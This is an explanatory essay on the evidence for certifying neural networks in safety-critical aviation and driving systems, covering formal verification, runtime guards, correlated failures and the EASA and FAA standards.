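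How fast a development process can build its own record depends on the target failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly nine hours a day completes 300,000 hours in about a month. If no failure occurs, those hours support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting a limit of one in ten million would take the same fleet nine years for each product, so it makes sense to start with components whose failure would do little harm. For now, EASA restricts networks trained without labelled examples to the least critical safety-related software, partly because their errors are harder to bound. But success at this level doesn't automatically carry over to more critical components, because a component can meet the looser limit and still fail far too often for the stricter one.

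Littlewood and Strigini find that a good development process and a long test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more, because the record of the process supports only a fairly weak belief before the test begins. They conclude that, for any kind of software, process evidence alone supports only modest claims.

### Gaps and remedies

At York, where AMLAS originated, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps in assurance that developers would have to close before autonomous AI-based systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. Their paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyses what causes uncertainty in the safety arguments for AI-based autonomous systems and reviews current research to find ways of reducing these gaps.

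Burton and colleagues propose extending conventional assurance and combining the extensions in a single framework. They claim only that this may go some way towards reducing the gaps. This is a significant concession to Bloomfield and Rushby, because Burton and colleagues are trying to make assurance of learned components work. The process-based argument could still work at lower levels of risk, where a component doesn't have to match the best conventional software.

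Another remedy is to keep checking the assumptions after approval. EASA wants developers to record data in service and use it to reassess safety. For example, they can compare the landing aid's position estimates with those from satellite navigation and, where an airport has one, a radio landing system. If the network keeps mistaking a road for a runway at one airfield, developers could discover from the records a condition that the experts left off their list. But they could do so only after aircraft had started using the system there, so the first pilots to encounter the problem would still have to notice it themselves.

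## Can mathematical proofs about a network replace an understanding of it?

A developer can prove some things about a trained network without knowing why training produced it. Once the developer freezes the weights, the network is a fixed formula that turns input numbers into output numbers. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that such a formula, or a program, satisfies a precisely stated property. A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody thought to try. A proof therefore gives a reason to believe one kind of fault is absent, which is what Bloomfield and Rushby want from understanding.

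### A proof about a small network

Suppose a network compares two sensors. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are their readings, each between 0 and 1, and its output y is an alarm score. It has two hidden units that use the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A verifier starts by propagating bounds through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation treats the units separately and allows both to reach 1 at once.

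The verifier then splits the problem into cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the proof is complete. If the developer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.8, the first case would have produced the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which gives y = 1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

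Each ReLU unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Their verifier, also named Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it adjusts the numbers. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Marabou is a later verifier from the same line of research.

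Another leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, relies on better bounds. When a is between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) never rises above the straight line (a + 1)/2. Adding the lines for both units in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The lines preserve the connection between the units, so the readings cancel out and this proof doesn't need to be split into cases. The tool passes such lines through every layer, adjusts them to tighten the bound, and splits into cases only if the bound is still too loose.

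### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example of network verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had built a table that lists the right advice for each situation, but it took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

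Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One says that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In mathematical form, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score whenever

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the other aircraft's direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- its heading is at least 3.10 radians from one's own, which is almost directly opposite, and
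- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's at least 960.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks that the property covers. It proved six of the ten properties in full. For another, it succeeded on 41 of 45 networks, which took more than four days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

It also found two kinds of violation. In one, a network that should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn did neither. The same disagreement with the original table had appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. In the other, 35 of 36 networks gave "clear of conflict" the worst possible score for some distant, slow aircraft. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property was wrong in this case, but a verifier can't determine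 whether a violation is the fault of the network or the property.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

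Engineers could write these properties because the inputs are physical quantities with units, and because the table that the networks compress already defined the right advice. Even so, ten properties leave much of the networks' behavior uncovered, and the one above applies only to a 300-foot range of distances. None of them guarantees that two aircraft will avoid each other if they follow the advice. That also depends on how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

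### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Some of its results were:

| Network's task | Number of weights | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
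| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Classifying pictures with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Classifying pictures into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a network's size alone is no longer the barrier to verification it was. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, raised the common objection that formal verifiers were slow, worked only on small networks of simple design, and could not handle real aerospace models. The difficulty of verification also depends on a network's design, as the transformers show, and on how many inputs the property covers. In some of the VGG-16 questions,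 only one pixel can change.

The image questions mostly concern local robustness, which is robustness around one chosen image, and the changes they allow can be tiny. For the transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Another set covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance an aircraft taxiing at ten metres per second travels in a millionth of a second.

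Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks make more mistakes. One network trained this way classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, its answer was correct and alpha-beta-CROWN proved that changes of up to 2/255 could not alter it. A similar network, tested for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and only 35.5% were both correct and proved. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Göring and colleagues studied classified about 96% correctly. A safety engineer would have to decide whether the proofs justify the extra errors on unaltered pictures.

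Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect. The organisers often can't detect a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. For instance, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. The designers of those questions had already removed most pictures with counterexamples, so the competition offers little evidence on whether the extra proofs are sound.

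Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a result close to the limit can change from one machine to another. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex, which itself used rounded arithmetic, could not guarantee its answers. An authority that relies on a proof would therefore also need evidence about the verifier and the aircraft's computer. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output their proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

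### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. Its answer is the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then the answer stays the same for every image within a distance

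R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The formula works because a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the vote can't change much.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, but it covers only the system that takes the vote, so the product has to run the network many times for each image. The developer estimates p from a sample, often of 100,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

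On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% accuracy, guaranteed against any change to the image within a distance of 0.5. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An image has 150,528 of these values, so a distance of 0.5 allows all of them to change by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image. It also allows a large change to a single pixel, but not the changes that ordinary weather makes to an image.

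Statistical verification estimates how often a system fails across its whole operational design domain. Durand and colleagues propose it for a vision-based landing system. They describe each landing by a few variables, such as the weather and the time of day, and use a method that concentrates simulated tests where failures are likely. To correct for the uneven sampling, the method weights each failure:

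failure probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of tests, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is how common the conditions xᵢ are in real use, and q(xᵢ) is how common they are in the tests. If fog occurs in one landing in a thousand but in half of the tests, each failure in fog counts as 0.002 of a failure. With the same number of tests, the testers get a much better estimate of the failure rate in fog.

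This can save a great deal of testing, but like other scenario-based testing it needs a realistic simulator and reliable figures for how common each condition is. The method Durand and colleagues adopt also fits a simpler model to the test results and uses it to estimate the failure probability. The estimate would leave out a small pocket of failures that both the tests and this model miss.

### Properties that nobody can write down

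"Recognise every pedestrian" is a reasonable requirement for a driverless car, but a verifier can't use it in that form. The mathematical version would be

for every image x in P, N(x) = "pedestrian",

where N is the network and P is the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody can define P. A program that could correctly decide whether any image belongs to P would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the developer could install it instead of the network.

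*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) finds the same problem with runways as with the sign classifier, since images have to stand in for the missing requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the specification must then cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. The developer still has to argue that the data are representative, which is a large part of learning assurance.

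Local robustness avoids the problem because a developer can define it without defining what a pedestrian is. But each proof covers only small changes to one chosen image, and the next image from a moving camera will almost certainly fall outside the range of every proof. A developer with proofs for 66% of the test images can estimate that a similar share of new images would be equally stable, but that is again a statistical claim, and it fails under distribution shift.

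Some researchers make the property easier to state by adding a second network that generates images. One set of questions in VNN-COMP concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The combined network takes only the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can cover whole ranges of these four inputs, and several tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so they don't cover puddles if it never learned to draw them. Other researchers simplify the images, as in a runway-alignment study that shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels to keep the model simple enough for a verifier.

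Even a correct proof of a good property can fail to prevent an accident. The ACAS Xu proofs cover what a network advises for given distances and speeds. If a faulty sensor reports that an aircraft is two miles away when it is only 1,600 feet away, the network may advise "clear of conflict", which is correct for the reported distance but wrong for the real one.

For these reasons, the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats formal methods as one kind of evidence among many. It also calls for evidence about the requirements, the data, the network's measured performance and its integration into the aircraft. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. With a verifier, engineers may not need to understand a network's weights, but they still have to understand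 the task well enough to state what the network must do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs to control much more capable AI systems. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers. The proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world,
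- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof could give an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it wouldn't have to rule harm out completely.

For a driverless car, the specification could say that the car must never hit a person. This is easy to express in terms of positions, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But the world model must then describe how people move and what a camera records when someone steps out in heavy rain. This moves much of the difficulty from the specification to the world model.

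Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve things too complex to model accurately, such as human biology. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. Dickson's objection is strongest for a general-purpose system that could affect almost anything, and weaker for a narrow one such as aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have good models of how aircraft fly. A limit on the probability of harm is misleading unless it includes the chance that the world model is wrong.

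Bengio and colleagues tried to include that chance in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Before the AI acts, the method checks the hypotheses that are still plausible and blocks the action if one predicts too high a risk of harm. The resulting bounds hold only if the true hypothesis is among those considered and has enough prior probability, and someone must still define harm. The work is theoretical, and the paper lists open problems to solve before anyone could use the method in practice.

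The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around the proposal. Supporters also hope that AI will do much of the verification work, and VNN-COMP 2026 offers some support for this. A two-person team built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers as incorrect. AI may therefore make proofs much easier to produce, but developers would still have to check the world model against real-world observations.

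## Can a system be safe around a network that is not trusted?

Designers can claim little about a network's safety and build protection around it, rather than rely on testing, careful development or proof to justify confidence in the network itself. The usual protection is a runtime guard, a separate component that checks the network's outputs during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The authority then certifies the whole system, and most of the safety case concerns the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective.

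### Runtime guards and backup controllers

Blocking an unsafe command doesn't help much if the machine still needs steering. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine gets close to an unsafe state. It must switch early enough for the simple controller to keep the machine safe.

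Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, develop this idea for driverless cars. Neural networks drive the car, and the guard watches for obstacles they have missed. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into obstacles. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle if

y ≥ kx + b,

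where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee limits how fast the car can safely go. Suppose the guard is certain to detect a one-metre-high obstacle from 40 metres away, and the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared (the figures are invented). Ignoring reaction time, the car can stop before the obstacle from at most √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h.

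In an earlier version of this design, the guard could only bring the car to a full stop, and it was so cautious that it could slow the car's progress considerably even when the networks had made no mistake. In Bansal and colleagues' version, when a plan breaks a safety limit, the guard first sends that limit back to the driving software, which calculates a new plan. The guard overrides the new plan only if that plan also breaks a limit.

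They prove that the car then always takes a safe action, provided that the check never approves an unsafe one, that the guard always has a safe action available, and that the car stays within the conditions the guard was designed for. The proof holds however badly the networks drive. But "safe" has a narrow meaning here, because the lidar guard detects that something is in the way without identifying it, and can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

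### How the failure rates combine

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much a simple component can make up for a complex one. Their work grew out of the two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers might make that claim.

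Let P_A be the probability that the complex system fails when the plant needs it, and P_B the probability that the simple system has any dangerous fault.

- The reactor stays on in an emergency only if both systems fail.
- The simple system can fail only if it has a fault. To be cautious, assume that if it has one, it fails every time the complex system does.
- The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the emergency. An emergency that is difficult enough to defeat the complex system therefore doesn't make a fault in the simple one any more likely.
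- The probability that both fail is then at most P_A × P_B.

Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for causes that would defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. With their example values, the result is

C + P_A × P_B = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 uses.

A neural network could replace the complex system without changing this calculation, because testing alone can supply P_A. By the 3/N rule, 3,000 representative uses without a failure would support a limit of 0.001. Engineers still need 99% prior confidence that the simple system has no dangerous faults. They have to understand that system to justify their confidence, but it is small enough to examine completely.

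Shared causes limit what the arrangement can achieve. Making the network ten times more reliable lowers the result only to 0.000011, and no improvement to either system can bring it below 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby took this cautious value of C from a limit that UK assessors apply to nuclear systems. They think C could plausibly be as low as one in ten million, but an assessor would have to justify that value.

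For a system that runs continuously, such as flight control, the formula becomes M + F × P_B. F is the failure rate of the main component, P_B is the probability that its monitor has a dangerous fault, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a level C component with a level A monitor can form a level A system. This is attractive for neural networks because the strictest requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers understand best.

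### The cost of false alarms

A guard can also cause danger by acting when it shouldn't. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have helped.

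Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft discarded that computer's low-fuel warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

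For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby consider it feasible to assure automatic emergency braking for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the brakes may come on unnecessarily, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding another learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. For example, the main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop hard. The middle system could change lanes before the emergency brake comes on, in case the object is dangerous. It needs much less assurance than the brake because it only serves to make emergency braking rarer.

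### Networks that fail together

A guard that has to recognise pedestrians or traffic lights will probably need machine learning. Nobody can then claim that it has no dangerous faults, so P_B is 1 and the formula gives C + P_A, which is no better than having no guard. A learned guard may still prevent many accidents, but to count this benefit, an assessor has to know how often the guard and the network fail on the same inputs.

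Even a modest tendency for two components to fail together makes a big difference. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) illustrates this with the measured correlation between two steps of an AI security system, each of which fails 5% of the time. Both would fail 0.25% of the time if they failed independently, but 1.67% of the time with the measured correlation. If one step served as a backup for the other, it would therefore reduce failures to a third of their original rate instead of a twentieth.

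D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, which show the same problem with images. On average, a copy was wrong on 24% of ordinary test pictures, and two copies disagreed on 16%. Two copies always disagree when only one is wrong, so both must have been wrong on at least (24 + 24 − 16) / 2 = 16% of the pictures. If they had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 6%. Networks that differ in more than their random seed might fail together less often.

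Voting can't correct a mistake that every network makes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Whatever rule combines their answers, the system will find at least one of the three objects and at most two. Developers can calculate these limits from test data before choosing a voting rule.

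Several studies of language models have found that different models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. If the same is true of camera networks, improving two networks may make each a less independent check on the other.

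Programs written by AI also have correlated failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

None of these results gives a joint failure rate for camera networks in a vehicle. A second network can be worth having even if its failures are not independent of the first network's. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that several versions of ordinary software may still provide useful gains in this case. Designers can also give each network a different kind of sensor. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this can reduce shared causes of failure but can't eliminate them. For example,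 thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard checks the network's inputs. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and blocks those above a threshold. If a network was trained only on daylight images, such a filter might block images taken at night.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) studies these detectors for a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. With simple detectors, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images often overlap considerably, so a threshold strict enough to block most unfamiliar images also blocks many ordinary ones. If a detector wrongly blocked 5% of ordinary images and the camera took one per second, the network would lose 180 usable images an hour.

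It is also unclear what counts as unfamiliar. Suppose the training images show dry runways by day, wet runways by day and dry runways at night, but no wet runways at night. A wet runway at night would then combine familiar conditions in a new way. Valentin asks whether a detector should flag such an input if the network handles it well. The answer affects how often the system shuts itself off.

Valentin's own design combines several deliberately varied networks to detect unfamiliar inputs, so it would work less well if the networks shared weaknesses. Even a perfect detector would not catch the mistakes a network makes on familiar inputs.

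### A runway-alignment system with three networks

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that combines redundant networks, input filters and an alarm, and whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova carried out the study with FAA sponsorship, but it is not FAA policy. They had already tried their form of safety argument on a level D example, and they assumed level A here to test it on a harder case.

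The system keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has a camera on the nose and one on each wing, each connected to its own input filter and neural network. Each filter blocks images outside what its network was trained for. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to work out a correction, and the autopilot carries it out.

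The study considers a small network that other researchers had trained on images from a flight simulator. All the images show one runway from a camera on the right wing, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. There were five versions, trained on different conditions:

| Training images | Error in the morning, afternoon and overcast | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 to 4.7 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.3 to 3.9 | 68.9 |
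| Overcast only | 1.2 to 3.9 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 58.1 to 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 2.7 to 3.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the version of the network trained on all conditions. Its error was about 16 at night and about 3 to 4 in the other conditions. These figures combine squared errors in position and angle, so they don't translate directly into metres. Because of the squaring, the network's typical errors were about twice as large at night as in the other conditions.

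An input filter could protect the morning-only network by blocking night images. But the chosen network trained on about 45,000 night images, so a filter that blocks only unfamiliar images would let night images through, even though the network is much less accurate on them.

The safety argument is based on the overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. A product must have all three:

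- Intent means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what the people who need the product want it to do.
- Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

To show intent, the developer needs requirements that are correct and complete, and training data that suit the expected conditions. To show correctness, the developer must verify the network against the requirements on data not used in development. Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can reliably identify the parts of a neural network that no requirement calls for.

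Paul and colleagues therefore argue for innocuity through failures. The developer must identify every way the network and its filter could contribute to an unacceptable effect, and set a requirement for each one. The requirement can apply to the network and filter or to the equipment that receives their output. Paul and colleagues include any network behaviour that could cause a failure elsewhere, even a wrong answer to an ordinary image. With a definition this broad, the developer does not have to predict every individual mistake, but something else in the aircraft has to catch those mistakes.

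In this design, the flight management system has to catch the networks' errors by announcing a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Much of the safety argument depends on this alarm, but the study doesn't show that it would be effective. The alarm wouldn't sound if two networks agreed on a wrong answer, which is easy to imagine at night, when all three cameras look at the same dark runway. The study doesn't analyze how often the networks would fail together, and it couldn't do so with images from a single camera position. No feasible test could show that they fail together rarely enough for level A.

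In the alarm requirement, Paul and colleagues also don't specify how large a difference counts as disagreement or how long a cycle lasts. None of the requirements they list sets a minimum accuracy for the estimates.

Even a timely alarm might not prevent an accident. The hazard analysis rates losing the data from all three units as catastrophic, just like receiving misleading data. A supervising pilot could respond to the alarm by taking over. The study also considers a version without a pilot but describes no backup controller for it.

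Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to calculate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. An assessor would need good answers to these questions before accepting the argument for a real level A system. Developers can still use the study to see which claims they would have to support with evidence.

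### Functions that suit a runtime guard

A guard works best when a simple measurement can reveal danger and the machine has a safe way to respond. For example, if a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, conventional navigation equipment can detect that it is near the edge, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back. A guard could also work for the runway sign classifier, because a taxiing aircraft can stop. The guard could use satellite positioning and an airport map to stop the aircraft before a runway, even if the network misread the sign.

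The approach only partly suits city driving. A lidar guard can prevent some collisions at limited speeds, but it can't determine who has right of way, and stopping isn't always safe, such as on a railway crossing. Designers can sometimes make the task easier to guard. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, for example, doesn't need to interpret traffic.

Runway alignment, as Paul and colleagues describe it, is a poor fit for this approach because the aircraft must keep steering after touchdown and the only check is a comparison between networks. An airport's radio landing system could independently measure the aircraft's sideways position, and a conventional controller could use that measurement to steer if the networks failed. However, this would work only at airports with such equipment, where an aircraft needs the networks less.

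## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

The researchers at GE assumed a level A network to test their safety argument on a hard case. In practice, EASA does not yet accept neural networks at level A or B, and the FAA wants applicants to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Both authorities look at how the developer built the network and how well it performs, but weigh the two differently.

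### The draft standard and its level C cap

Both authorities accept DO-178C for ordinary software, so a manufacturer can follow one process for both markets. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983 as the equivalent standard for learned components. It was still unpublished in early December 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, after an earlier target of June 2026 was missed. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments.

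The draft combines both kinds of evidence. It sets process objectives for a component's requirements, data, training, verification and installation, following the same W-shaped path as EASA's guidance. The objectives depend on how much harm a failure could do. But SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

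Suppose the requirements allow a runway sign classifier to misread one sign in 1,000 (an invented figure). On this view, a network that misreads fewer is good enough. This is a practical standard, because a network with known errors can't be free of faults. However, the measured error rate holds in service only if the test images are representative, and the process evidence has to show that they are.

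The first issue covers only networks that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, and only up to level C. The sign classifier could therefore trigger a warning or the brakes, but it couldn't steer the aircraft. The committee says the cap guards against "novelty uncertainties". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its members have not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

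The cap reflects a judgement that engineers understand the inner workings of a network less well than those of a conventional program. An authority can certify a conventional program at level A, but the standard would offer no route to level A for a network that matched the program's results in every test. Some of the extra work at level A examines the structure of the code, and engineers learn almost nothing about a network from such checks.

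The cap also falls close to the point where testing becomes impractical. With 1,000 units running day and night, it takes 13 days to show that a system meets the level C limit and more than three years to show that it meets the level B limit. Testing can make up for much of what engineers don't know about a network up to level C, but above that the authority would need some other reason for confidence.

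That reason might be experience. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's similar limit to machine learning's short operational record and the lack of accepted assurance techniques, and they expect EASA to revisit the limit as techniques improve. If a long enough record could raise the cap, understanding would not be strictly necessary.

This level applies to the learned component, so a designer might still be able to use a level C network in a more critical system with a level A monitor. But EASA's guidance doesn't allow a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system, and the FAA refused such a reduction in its first project with a neural network.

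### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA prefers to publish general guidance before it approves products. The guidance isn't law, but EASA can make it binding on a single project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA issued it after receiving a proposal to use a network trained by deep learning. It lists "limits to human comprehension" of the software's behaviour as a difficulty, but not as a reason to refuse approval. The applicant has to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning.

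EASA has since widened the concept paper, which now sorts systems by AI level, or how much a system decides by itself. This is separate from the design assurance level. For example, a system that only advises the pilot has a low AI level, but it could still need a high design assurance level if bad advice were dangerous.

| AI level | Who decides | First EASA guidance | Covered by the rules proposed in 2025 |
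|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person, with the system's help | December 2021 | Yes |
| 2 | The system can act, but a person can override it | March 2024 | Yes |
| 3 | The system, with a person at a distance or nobody | Draft of June 2026 | No |

EASA published the proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They would turn much of the guidance into detailed specifications and bring aviation into line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had yet to respond to them, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic management. Meanwhile, EASA handles early applications through special conditions and similar project-specific documents.

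The proposed rules also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules. This wording excludes level A but not obviously level B, so the rules may cover slightly more systems than the draft standard.

The June 2026 draft of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

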